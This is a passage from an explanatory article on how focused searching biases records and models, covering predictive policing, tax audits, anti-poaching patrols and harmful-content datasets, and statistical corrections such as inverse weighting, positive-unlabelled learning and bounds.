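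Convergence to this limit can be extremely slow. Ignoring chance, the ratio of black to red balls grows as the number of red balls to the power λ_S/λ_N − 1, which is 0.1 here. For the south to go from an even start to 90% of patrols, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the south's rate were 20%, ninefold growth would be enough. When the rates are close, the starting record and early luck matter far more in practice than the eventual lock-in.

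Discarding old records speeds up the lock-in, because each new find makes up a larger part of what remains. Ensign and colleagues ran 1,000-day simulations in which every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two Oakland areas. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulations converged on sending every patrol there.

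#### Do reports from the public stop the loop?

Police also learn about crime from residents, whose reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that reports and discoveries count equally and both follow the true rates. The long-run share of patrols going south, *x*, must then equal the south's share of new records:

*x* = λ_S(1 + *x*) / [λ_S(1 + *x*) + λ_N(2 − *x*)]

In 1 + *x*, the 1 stands for the south's reports, which always arrive, and the *x* stands for its discoveries, which happen only when an officer is there. With rates of 10% and 11%, the solution is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, the solution is 59.9%, and the correct value is 56.7%.

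Ensign and colleagues stress that reports can't remove the error entirely, but on these figures reports remove most of it. A bigger weakness is that this assumes people report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues say considerable evidence contradicts. Lum and Isaac note that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police. So a second source of data helps only to the extent that its gaps differ from the gaps in the patrol data.

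### Discounting finds where the search was heavy

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. After each discovery, draw a second ball, and record the discovery only if the two colours differ. If 90% of patrols go north, this drops about 90% of the north's discoveries and 10% of the south's. With *p*_N and *p*_S for the shares of patrols, the chance of adding a ball is now

north: *p*_N × λ_N × *p*_S  south: *p*_S × λ_S × *p*_N

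Both products contain the same patrol shares, so new balls are added in the ratio of the true rates. In regions A and B, where 10 of every 11 visits went to A, the rule would keep one in 11 of A's 32 finds and 10 in 11 of B's 3.2. That leaves 2.9 in each region, which matches their equal true rates, but the rule discards about 29 of the 35 finds.

The correction only changes what goes into the model, so a police force could apply it without altering the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland data, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the correction, the division of patrols varied widely from run to run, while with it the division stayed around the correct value but was still very noisy. Reports from the public don't need the correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

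Like weighting by one over the chance of inspection, the rule can't help with a district that nobody visits. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, draw on earlier work showing that a system that records outcomes only for the cases it selects must give every case some chance of selection. They add that corrections become unstable when that chance is small. In practice, someone has to decide how much of a search to do at random, given what is lost by doing so.

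### Nine years of simulated tax audits

Henderson and colleagues measured that cost using the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had audited every return in this set, the researchers could let a program choose which ones to "audit" and show it the outcomes of only those. Each year the program could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. They ran every method on the same 20 random subsets, each containing 80% of the returns.

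Results arrived a year late, as they usually do in real audits, so every method had to choose returns at random in the first two years. After that, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted the under-reported tax on each return. Each year the program also had to estimate the average misreporting across all taxpayers. It did this by averaging the model's predictions, except in bin sampling and fully random selection.

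| How the program chose audits | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Typical error | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions first ("greedy") | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8 | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest greedy | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5 | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0 | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7 | 13.1% | 53.1% |

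The average error is what remains after overestimates and underestimates in different runs cancel out. The spread, in percentage points, measures how much the runs differ, and the typical error (a root mean square) combines the average error and the spread. The spread and typical error for random selection are slightly inconsistent, since the typical error should be at least as large as the spread.

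The random share cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1% and cost $2.3 million, about 5% of the greedy total. That loss is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the first three methods overlap. Larger random shares lowered recovery further, to $38.7 million with 20% of audits chosen at random and $33.1 million with 40%.

Favouring returns with uncertain predictions, on the theory that they might turn out to be valuable, did not work as a substitute. This method recovered $42.4 million, but its average error was 15.3%, nearly as bad as greedy selection's. The model's errors were larger for high earners, so the method selected more of them for audit without recovering more tax.

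#### How adaptive bin sampling works

Adaptive bin sampling is meant to give an unbiased estimate without giving up much revenue. In the version shown in the table, it uses 80% of the budget, 480 audits, on the returns with the highest predictions. It then sorts the other returns into bins with similar predictions and gives each bin a probability that rises with its predicted risk. For each of the remaining 120 audits, it draws a bin using these probabilities, then picks a return at random from that bin. Every bin has a minimum probability so that low-risk returns are still sampled.

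The chance of auditing a particular return in a bin is therefore

*p* = 120 × (probability of the bin) ÷ (number of returns in the bin)

To estimate the total, the program counts each randomly drawn return 1/*p* times and each of the 480 certain ones once. A return with misreporting *r* contributes *r*/*p* with probability *p*, which averages out at *r*. The estimate is thus right on average even if the model's predictions are poor. (The researchers also apply the IRS's own sampling weights, left out here for simplicity.)

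Suppose the remaining returns fall into three bins:

| Bin | Returns | Probability of the bin | Expected audits | Returns each audit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7,000 | 20% | 24 | 292 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 30% | 36 | 69 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 50% | 60 | 17 |

This also explains the large spread, because a few draws can move the estimate a long way. If one of the 24 low-risk audits finds $10,000 of unreported tax, it adds $2.9 million to the estimated total, or about $265 per return in the pool. Bin sampling also starts over each year, while the model keeps what it learned from earlier audits.

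In a single year, bin sampling's estimate would typically have a larger error than the greedy one (34.2% compared with 21.5%). But its errors tend to cancel over many years, whereas a persistent bias does not. Henderson and colleagues prefer it because United States agencies have been required to produce statistically valid estimates, and a model-based estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased. The 10% random share would have been the better choice here for someone who only wanted the closest estimate.

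#### Why greedy selection did so well

Greedy selection recovered the most tax, although one might expect from the urn model that it would get stuck on a few familiar kinds of return and miss the rest. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident, because the model made mistakes, the mix of returns changed from year to year, and many of the returns it picked resembled ones a random draw would have picked. It also began with 1,200 random audits, more than a fifth of its nine-year total.

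The pool also weakened the feedback loop. It was a stratified random sample that overrepresented groups with a lot of misreporting, so in 2014 the average misreporting was $5,024 per return in the sample but $1,218 among taxpayers as a whole. And 600 audits covered about 5% of the pool, while the IRS audited only 0.5% of individual returns in 2016 (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*). Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population.

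The non-random audits also helped with training, since the model recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less when the researchers fitted it only to the random audits. They suggest that the IRS might gain by training on its risk-selected audits too, provided that it corrects for the imbalance. So in this study the focused search did little harm to finding the next bad return, and mainly harmed estimates of misreporting across the whole population.

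Those estimates can show that a search is going to the wrong places. Black and colleagues compared 71,900 random audits with 791,900 risk-selected ones. In the random audits, the rate of misreporting rose with income, but in recent years the IRS had audited people on low to middle incomes at least as often as high earners. This may have been because audits of poorer taxpayers are often cheap and done by post, rather than because of a feedback loop. The mismatch would have been hard to see without the random audits, although they also under-report evasion by people with high incomes.

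### Fraud detection and content moderation

Henderson and colleagues describe content moderation as the same problem, because a platform wants its reviewers to remove the worst posts but also wants to know how common violations are. These aims call for reviewing different posts. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), which has an author at Meta, studies how to order posts for review so that people see violations less often. That goal is sensible for removal, but a training set built from such a queue would probably contain too few violations that attract little attention.

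*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) covers how to divide a budget of human answers between questions that a language model has also answered, when the goal is estimation. If the remaining error for a question is its importance *w* times its difficulty *A*, divided by the number of human answers, and each answer costs *c*, the best number of answers is proportional to √(*wA*/*c*). A question four times as important gets only twice as many answers, and every question that matters gets some. But an organisation doesn't know the difficulties at the start, so it has to use some answers to learn them.

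A loop can also pass from one system to the next. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, one task was to decide which of 308 couriers were stealing orders. An older risk engine had warned all of them without removing them from the service. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained several models on labels drawn from the engine's earlier removals and from cases of theft that staff had confirmed. Its models reached a ranking score of 0.932 on later cases with the same kind of label. Much of that score may reflect agreement with the old engine, including its mistakes. The instructions had recommended these labels, so the result is little evidence of what the agent would have chosen unprompted, and the agent noted that they were proxies rather than proof. The company's data contained better evidence elsewhere for separating thieves from unlucky couriers.

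## Correcting records that came from uneven searching

Random audits prevent much of this distortion, but many organisations already have years of records from uneven searching and want to use them. Several methods can correct such records, but they all need some information about how cases entered the record, and they fail where that information is missing.

### Weighting by one over the chance of inspection

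Inverse-probability weighting, the standard correction mentioned earlier, counts each inspected case as one divided by its chance of inspection. In the example of regions A and B, with random inspections, the weights are 2.5 in A (5,000 ÷ 2,000) and 25 in B (5,000 ÷ 200):

A: 32 finds × 2.5 = 80 failures

B: 3.2 finds × 25 = 80 failures

The two regions now correctly appear equally risky. Both totals are still below the true 100 because the weights correct for inspection but not for the 20% of failures that inspectors miss. Dividing by 0.8 would correct for those missed failures, but someone has to measure that detection rate separately, for example by hiding dummy snares for patrols to find.

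The weights do not make up for B's lack of data, because they multiply a count and its error by the same number. A count of finds typically varies by about its square root, which is 18% of A's 32 finds and 56% of B's 3.2, and weighting leaves these percentages unchanged. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), gives about 727 here. The 2,200 uneven inspections therefore give about as precise an estimate of the overall failure rate as 727 inspections spread evenly.

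The problem gets worse as the smallest inspection chance approaches zero. In Chang and Wiens's rule, the variance (the squared typical error) grows like 1/[η(1 − η)], where η is a lower bound on the inspection chances. By that rule, a lower bound of 1% gives about 25 times the variance of a lower bound near 50%. If the chance is zero, there are no inspected cases to weight.

Weights also fail when inspectors follow clues that are missing from the record. In the version of the example where B's inspectors act on suspicion, they detect 16 failures, and a weight of 25 turns these into 400. The right weight was 5, because the inspectors chose one in five of the real failures, but the record shows only that they chose one in 25 of all cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* tested this on 10,459 home loans with known repayment, hiding some outcomes as if simulated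 loan officers had rejected the applicants. The officers relied partly on a clue that the classifiers never saw. Classifiers trained on the labelled loans did about as well with weights as without them.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Some records list the failures found but not the other cases inspected. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. Positive-unlabelled learning treats every unrecorded case as unknown. It starts from the relation given earlier, that the chance a case is recorded as a failure equals the chance it is a failure times its propensity score, which is the chance that a real failure enters the record.

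The simplest correction, due to Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assumes that the propensity score is the same number, *c*, for every failure, whatever its features. Dividing by it gives

P(failure | *x*) = P(recorded | *x*) ÷ *c*

A developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict which cases the record lists, then divides its scores by *c*.

The record alone does not determine *c*. The 35.2 recorded failures among the 10,000 cases in A and B fit 200 real failures with *c* = 17.6% and 3,520 real failures with *c* = 1% equally well. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, review the extra assumptions that researchers use to estimate *c*. All of these assumptions attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low *c*. One is that every case of some kind is a failure, so the share of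 those cases recorded as failures equals *c*. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the features are weak. If region is the only feature, A would have to be that kind, and the method would count all 5,000 of its cases as failures.

Even the correct *c* does not fix an uneven search. When uninspected cases are labelled clean, the classifier scores A at 0.64% and B at 0.064%. Dividing both by *c* (0.176) gives 3.6% and 0.36%, but the true rate in both is 2%. Dividing every score by the same number keeps them in the same order, so this correction helps only with the overall level.

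#### When the chance of a record depends on features

Bekker and colleagues let the propensity score, now written *e*, vary with the features. It is 0.32 in A (0.4 × 0.8) and 0.032 in B (0.04 × 0.8). Each recorded failure represents 1/*e* real ones, all but one of which are among the unlabelled cases. The method therefore counts each recorded failure 1/*e* times. It also adds a "clean" copy of each recorded failure with a negative weight, 1 − 1/*e*, to cancel the unlabelled failures wrongly counted as clean.

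| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 32 | 3.2 |
| Weight of each (1/*e*) | 3.125 | 31.25 |
| Corrected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Unlabelled cases | 4,968 | 4,996.8 |
| Total of the negative weights | −68 | −96.8 |
| Corrected clean cases | 4,900 | 4,900 |

In training, the same weights multiply the penalties for wrong scores. Bekker and colleagues prove that the total penalty then equals, on average, the total that the true labels would give. The propensity scores need to be right only for real failures, but underestimates are more harmful than overestimates. Halving *e* in B would give an estimate of 200 failures instead of 100, and doubling it would give 50.

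If nobody knows *e*, their method estimates it together with the failure chance, *f*, by alternating between two steps. It first uses the current guesses to work out how likely each unlabelled case is to be a failure:

*f*(1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *fe*)

With the true values, this chance is 1.4% in A and 1.9% in B, because the heavier search in A left fewer failures unfound. The method then refits both models using these chances as weights, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. In the researchers' experiments, accounting for biased selection improved the classifiers even when the selection mechanism was unknown.

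The data only give the product of *e* and *f*. If both can depend on every feature, a low recorded rate could mean few failures or little searching. Bekker and colleagues therefore require *e* to depend on fewer features than *f* does. The example of A and B can't meet this requirement, because its only feature determines *e*. Many focused searches will also struggle to meet it, because searchers go where they expect failures, so the features that predict failure also predict inspection. The problem is worse if recording depends on clues missing from the data. According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), modelling is then impossible unless someone obtains those clues.

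A related method by Chang and Wiens can use records that show who was inspected. They first train a model on tested patients and estimate every patient's chance of being tested. The model then fills in a chance of failure for each untested patient and learns from these values alongside the real results. An extra term lowers the scores of untested patients who had a high chance of being tested, which offsets the usual bias against groups that doctors seldom test. The term has no effect for patients with no chance of being tested, so the model learns nothing new about them.

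### Using recorded patrol effort against poaching

Park rangers often record how far they walked as well as what they found. Xu and colleagues used patrol distance to correct the records of the two Ugandan parks and Srepok, the Cambodian sanctuary. Rangers' GPS trackers typically logged a position every half hour, and the researchers joined these points to estimate the kilometres patrolled in each one-kilometre square over three months. Finds are reliable, so the correction only has to deal with patrols that found nothing. The longer such a patrol was, the better the evidence that the square was clean.

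The researchers built on an earlier method called iWare-E:

1. They set a series of thresholds for patrol effort, 20 in the Ugandan parks and 10 in Srepok, spaced so that each step removed a similar amount of data.
2. At each threshold, they dropped the negatives with less effort than that and kept every positive.
3. They trained a separate model on each of the resulting datasets.
4. They combined the models' predictions, choosing how much each should count by how well the mixture predicted data held back from training.

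The models used 19 to 22 features, such as slope, animal density, and distance to rivers, roads and patrol posts. One feature was the previous period's patrol effort, in case patrols had deterred poachers. The researchers left out the current period's effort because nobody would know it in advance.

Srepok was the hardest case, with only 155 positives among its 43,269 data points (0.36%), and only 76 among 30,569 in the dry season (0.25%). The researchers trained each model on three years of data and tested it on the fourth. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), a ranking score like the one the heart study used, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

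| Average AUC over three test years | Decision trees, no filtering | Decision trees, filtered | Gaussian processes, no filtering | Gaussian processes, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 0.599 | 0.699 | 0.633 | 0.697 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.626 | 0.720 | 0.635 | 0.721 |
| Srepok, all year | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.619 | 0.784 |
| Srepok, dry season | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.626 | 0.757 |

A Gaussian process is a model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Across three types of model, filtering and combining raised AUC by an average of 0.100 and helped in 34 of 36 comparisons. The size of the gain in Srepok is uncertain because there were only 76 dry-season positives over six years. A test year would have about 13, and with that few, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.08.

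The larger problem is that the test labels also came from patrols. A square where rangers missed every snare counted as a negative, so a model could raise its AUC by better predicting where rangers find snares. The filter can also overcorrect. Suppose a remote district has 150 lightly patrolled squares, five of them with finds. A high threshold that removes the other 145 raises the share of positive squares from 3% to 100%. Combining models from many thresholds balances overcorrection against undercorrection, but the researchers chose the balance that best fit the same patrol records.

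#### Field tests

Field tests were a better check, because Xu and colleagues sent rangers to rarely patrolled places. They classed areas as high, medium or low risk and didn't tell the rangers which was which. The table shows how many of the patrolled squares had signs of poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
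| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |

A second Srepok trial, in February and March 2019, produced finds in 7 of 22 high-risk squares and in no low-risk ones. Differences this large would be unlikely by chance in either park (*p*-values of about 0.01 for Murchison Falls, and 0.02 and 0.007 for the two Srepok trials).

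The Murchison Falls results are weaker than they look because rangers searched the high-risk squares more, even though they didn't know how the squares were classified. In the first trial, they covered about 4 km per high-risk square and 1.3 km per low-risk square. They made fewer finds per kilometre in the high-risk squares (0.08 compared with 0.16), although the low-risk figure is based on two finds. In the first Srepok trial, rangers searched the squares nearly equally, covering 2.3 to 2.8 km per square, so that trial gives the best evidence that the model had learned something about poachers.

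Rangers also removed over 1,000 snares in the first month at Srepok, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is weaker evidence for the model because the trial had no comparison group for that total, and Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier trial for comparing its finds with historical averages.

They also used the Gaussian processes to plan patrol routes that avoid squares with uncertain predictions, and report that this increases detection by 30% on average. They calculated that figure by scoring the routes with the model's own predictions and uncertainties, not from patrols. Avoiding uncertain squares would also keep rangers out of the places with the least data. The researchers point out that a park could instead use the uncertainty maps to send patrols to those places and reduce the bias.

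### Comparing searchers who make different choices

If several inspectors receive similar cases but some check more of them than others, comparing their results can give some information about the cases skipped by those who check fewer. This can work even when inspectors use clues missing from the record, as long as cases are assigned at random.

Suppose two inspectors each receive a random share of the cases and never miss a failure. Both can see which cases look suspicious, but the record doesn't show which ones do.

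| Cases, by how suspicious they look | Share of all cases | Failure rate | Failures as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Less suspicious | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Least suspicious | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |

The first inspector checks only the top group and finds failures in 6% of her caseload. The second checks the top two groups and finds failures in 8% of his. The true rate is 8.4%.

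*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the assignment of inspectors as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets inspected but has no other connection with who is a failure. With two inspectors, its formula for the failure rate is

(difference in finds) ÷ (difference in inspections) = (8% − 6%) ÷ (60% − 20%) = 5%

This answer must be wrong, because the second inspector alone found 8%. The formula assumes that the extra cases he checks have the same failure rate as cases in general. Here they don't, because both inspectors check cases in the same order, starting with the most suspicious. The assumption would hold if the features recorded everything relevant to failure, or if the unrecorded clues that guide inspection had nothing to do with failure. The paper calls the assumption too strong for many real settings.

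Without it, the two inspectors' results still give a range. The rate must be at least 8%, the larger of their two shares of finds. It can be at most 48%, the second inspector's 8% plus the 40% he left unchecked. The first inspector's results allow a rate of up to 86%, so they don't lower that maximum. Adding more inspectors can narrow the range but never widen it.

The paper also trains classifiers from these ranges. The classifier should call a kind of case a failure if its whole range lies above 50%, and clean if the whole range lies below. If the range straddles 50%, the classifier leans towards the side where the range extends further, and that kind of case counts for less in training. In the home-loan experiment with ten simulated officers, this approach did better than training on the labelled loans alone, and its advantage grew as the hidden clue became more important. It even beat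 the exact formula in simulations that satisfied the formula's assumption, perhaps because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate.

This method suits lending better than a search for rare failures. It minimizes wrong classifications, and when 1% of messages are failures, calling every message clean is wrong only 1% of the time. In the inspectors' example, the whole range from 8% to 48% is below 50%, so the classifier would flag nothing. A moderator would have to weight missed failures more heavily than false alarms.

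#### Testing a model against a stricter judge

In the bail study, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used a related technique, called contraction, to evaluate a model rather than train one. Suppose courts assign defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear in court. A stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 72 fail to appear. To compare the model with the stricter judge, evaluators take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and count the 100 that the model rates riskiest as detained. If 40 of those 100 failed to appear, 50 of the remaining 800 did, so the model would have beaten the stricter judge's 72.

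Contraction can't test a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also provides no information about the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained, some of whom the model might have released. In a search for failures, the inspector who checks the most cases corresponds to the lenient judge, and no one knows whether the cases this inspector skips are failures. D'Amour credits recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on the heuristics evaluators use for this kind of problem.

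#### Using agreement between experts as a label

All the methods so far fail on cases that no one ever inspects. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using the experts' own decisions as labels where the experts agree. Usually only one expert has handled each case, so agreement has to be inferred:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions.
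2. Select the cases where it predicts one decision with high confidence, such as 95%.
3. Check how much each of those predictions would change if one expert's past cases counted slightly more. Discard the predictions that depend on one or a few people.
4. Use the predicted decision as the label for the cases that remain, and the observed outcome for the others.

The third step matters because experts rarely receive cases at random. If one call worker handles all the night calls, a confident prediction about night calls may reflect only that worker's habits.

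De-Arteaga and colleagues applied this to calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The usual training label is whether the child was later removed from home, which misses children at risk whose families needed a different kind of help. Call workers treated some of these cases as high-risk, and the new labels made the model significantly more precise on them.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, which the data can't confirm. This is a serious weakness for a focused search. If every inspector skips a region because they all believe it is safe, the method will label that region clean even if it contains failures. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn about shared biases and suggest checking whether the resulting labels treat demographic groups differently, but they say this check is not conclusive.

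Asking experts directly has similar risks. Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, worked with a Chinese nature reserve where about 30 data points a year were positive, 9,300 came from patrols that found nothing, and 44,500 came from places nobody had patrolled. They grouped the map's cells by their features, first into 40 clusters and then into 50, and asked experts to score the threat in each cluster from 1 to 10. Each cell received the lower of its two scores, and unpatrolled cells that scored 6 or more joined the training set as positives. This improved predictions, and the experts had to give only 90 scores instead of tens of thousands. But the researchers also added random unpatrolled cells as negatives, because they reasoned that rangers had chosen not to go there. This repeats the old practice of treating uninspected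 cases as clean, and the negative labels it produces are only as reliable as the rangers' judgement.

### Ranges when the data cannot give one answer

Where none of these assumptions is believable, a developer can use partial identification, which gave a failure rate between 0.4% and 96.4% for region B under suspicion-led inspection. If the developer can at least assume that the inspectors' suspicions were better than chance, the 4,800 uninspected cases should fail no more often than the inspected ones, 10% of which failed. This lowers the upper limit to 10%. New data can narrow the range further. If 300 random inspections of those 4,800 cases found five failures, which is about what the true rate would produce, the range would be roughly 0.9% to 4.1%.

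*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that a wide range can still be enough to choose between an existing classifier and a replacement. Cases that both classify the same way don't affect the comparison. The worst case for the replacement is that the existing classifier is right on every unlabelled case where they disagree. The paper therefore fills in every missing label with the existing classifier's decision. If the replacement still makes fewer errors, it is better whatever the missing labels are.

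Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases have labels, and on those the existing classifier makes 120 errors and the replacement makes 60. If the two disagree on 40 of the unlabelled cases, the replacement makes at most 40 more errors than the existing classifier there, so it makes at least 20 fewer overall. If they disagree on 80, the replacement could make 20 more errors overall, so the data don't show which classifier is better.

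The paper proves a more demanding version, in which a single replacement must be more accurate for each of two groups of people without widening the gap between the shares of the two groups that it flags. It also gives a method for finding the replacement with the largest guaranteed improvement. The paper's conditions exclude any kind of case that has no labels, or labels of only one outcome, so it too offers no guarantee for places that nobody searched. The results are theoretical so far, and the researchers are still working on software and applications to real data.

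| Correction | Information it needs | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | The chance of inspection for each kind of case | Places with no inspections, unrecorded clues, and failures that inspectors missed |
| Positive-unlabelled learning with a constant chance | The share of all failures that the record contains | Any effect of uneven searching on the ranking |
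| Positive-unlabelled learning with a varying chance | The chance of a record for each kind of failure, or features that affect failure but not recording | Places with no chance of a record, and unrecorded clues |
| Filtering negatives by effort | The search effort behind each negative | Places with no patrols, and errors that the test labels share |
| Comparing several searchers | Random assignment of cases, and searchers who inspect different shares | Uncertainty about cases that every searcher skips |
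| Contraction | The same, plus one searcher who inspects a large share | Training labels, and evaluation beyond what that searcher inspected |
| Expert agreement | Past decisions by several experts | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Bounds | The record, and any limits that someone can defend | A range too wide to settle the decision |

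## How examples of harmful content are collected, and what that does to classifiers

Collections of harmful text often come with no record of which texts were inspected, whereas park rangers log where they walk and a tax authority knows which returns it has audited. Without that record, a developer can't work out the chance that each text was inspected, which most corrections for selection bias need. Developers do usually know how the examples were gathered, and each method leaves typical gaps.

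### Why collectors don't sample at random

A random sample of real traffic would avoid most of these gaps, but it would contain very little harm. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 20,000 random tweets that users in Kenya posted on one day in September 2022. Three people read each tweet, and they found 31 hateful ones. Across the eight languages and four countries in the study, hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets.

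Some kinds of harm are rarer still in the messages people send to AI systems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the moderation classifier OpenAI had built by 2022. Of the prompts the researchers sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful and threatening. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four of the first kind and two of the second. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) checked 5,000 samples of real traffic at IBM for health advice, which some companies don't want a chatbot to give, and found eight cases (0.16%).

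*Look and You Will Find It* (Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, 2023) concludes that some selection bias seems unavoidable when reviewers are scarce and the classifier has to perform reasonably well. Searching selectively is therefore often sensible, but the collector still needs to know what the search leaves out.

### Five channels

| Channel | Likely to over-represent | Likely to under-represent |
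|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Topics and groups that the keywords name | Harm in coded or everyday words |
| User reports | Harm that upsets someone who sees it | Harm that everyone involved wanted |
| Flags from an existing classifier | Forms that the classifier already recognises | Forms that it scores low |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harm) | Attacks that testers find interesting | Routine misuse, and harm that takes expertise the testers lack |
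| Synthetic generation from a written policy | Textbook violations in the generator's own style | Cases that the policy's writers didn't foresee |

Researchers have studied keyword search in some detail, but the entries for user reports and red teaming rest mostly on reasoning about how those channels work.

In a keyword search, the collector keeps only posts that contain certain words. Every other post has no chance of being inspected, and weighting can't correct for that. Keyword searches also don't always find a higher proportion of abuse than random sampling. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) searched a collection of Wikipedia discussion comments for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They found that 6.2% of the matches were abusive, compared with 9.5% of comments drawn at random from the same collection.

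User reports depend on someone objecting. Insults usually have a target who might complain, but a person who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud is unlikely to report the answer. Reports can also fill a collection with the writing of a few people. The Wikipedia collection's creators increased its share of abuse by adding comments from users blocked for personal attacks. Razo and Kübler point out that this may bias the collection towards particular authors.

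A classifier trained on an earlier classifier's flags inherits its blind spots. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues estimated that the moderation service had labelled only about a fifth of the harmful posts, so a classifier trained on those labels would have few examples like the posts the service missed. Weerts and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulation of a fraud detector that retrained daily on its own alerts. Using some of the reviews to check the transactions with the least certain predictions reduced the effects of the initial bias more than using them to check random transactions. The result is preliminary, and the simulated conditions favoured the method, because fraud was raised from 0.5% of transactions to 10% and reviewers never made mistakes. In the simulated tax audits, favouring uncertain returns hardly improved the estimates of misreporting, so the benefit may depend on what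 the labels are for.

Red teamers and text generators create their examples instead of finding them in traffic, so these examples have no inspection chance. How often each form of harm appears depends on what the red teamers thought of or what the generator's instructions asked for. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares two sets of instructions. One gives the generator only a definition of the target and a single example, while the other also lists the kinds of conversation the classifier will process. A developer working only from a written policy is closer to the first case.

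Examples that cover topics well may still not reproduce how people talk. *DialogPII* (2026) trained detectors of personal information on synthetic dialogues and tested them on ten real telephone conversations, where they scored lower than on synthetic test dialogues. Possible reasons include the hesitations of spontaneous speech and differences in how people give phone numbers and postcodes. Ten conversations are too few to measure the drop with any confidence.

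### How football became a sign of sexism

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, studied what such gaps do to a classifier. They trained the same simple text classifier on each of six public datasets of abusive posts. The creators of three datasets had started from random samples and then boosted the share of abuse. The creators of the other three had searched by topic or keyword, or chosen where to look in some other way.

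The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. They calculated it separately for abusive and clean posts and averaged the two. A classifier that called every post clean would score about 47 on the two largest datasets. The table shows each classifier's score on those two datasets and on posts from its own dataset that were held back from training.

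| Training data | Collection | Posts | F1 on its own dataset | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on Founta's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Boosted random | 312,737 | 88.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 59,357 | 87.3 | 84.7 | – |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | Boosted random | 1,525 | 83.3 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | Focused | 3,438 | 71.8 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
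| Waseem (Twitter) | Focused | 16,165 | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Focused | 15,000 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 65.9 |

The Waseem dataset was the most widely used of the six, and the classifier trained on it scored about 20 points lower on other data. The drop was about the same on Founta's tweets, which came from the same platform, as on Wikipedia comments, so a change of platform can't be the main reason. Training on Razavi's 1,525 posts also gave better results on both large datasets than training on Waseem's 16,165 or Kumar's 15,000.

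Wiegand and colleagues attributed the high score of classifiers trained and tested on Waseem's dataset partly to its topics. The search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and these were often sexist. The words most associated with abuse in the dataset therefore included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In Founta's dataset, they were mostly swear words and slurs.

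The researchers then collected 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport and ran the Waseem classifier on them. It flagged 70% as abusive, but at most about 5% were, so at least about 13 of every 14 flags were wrong.

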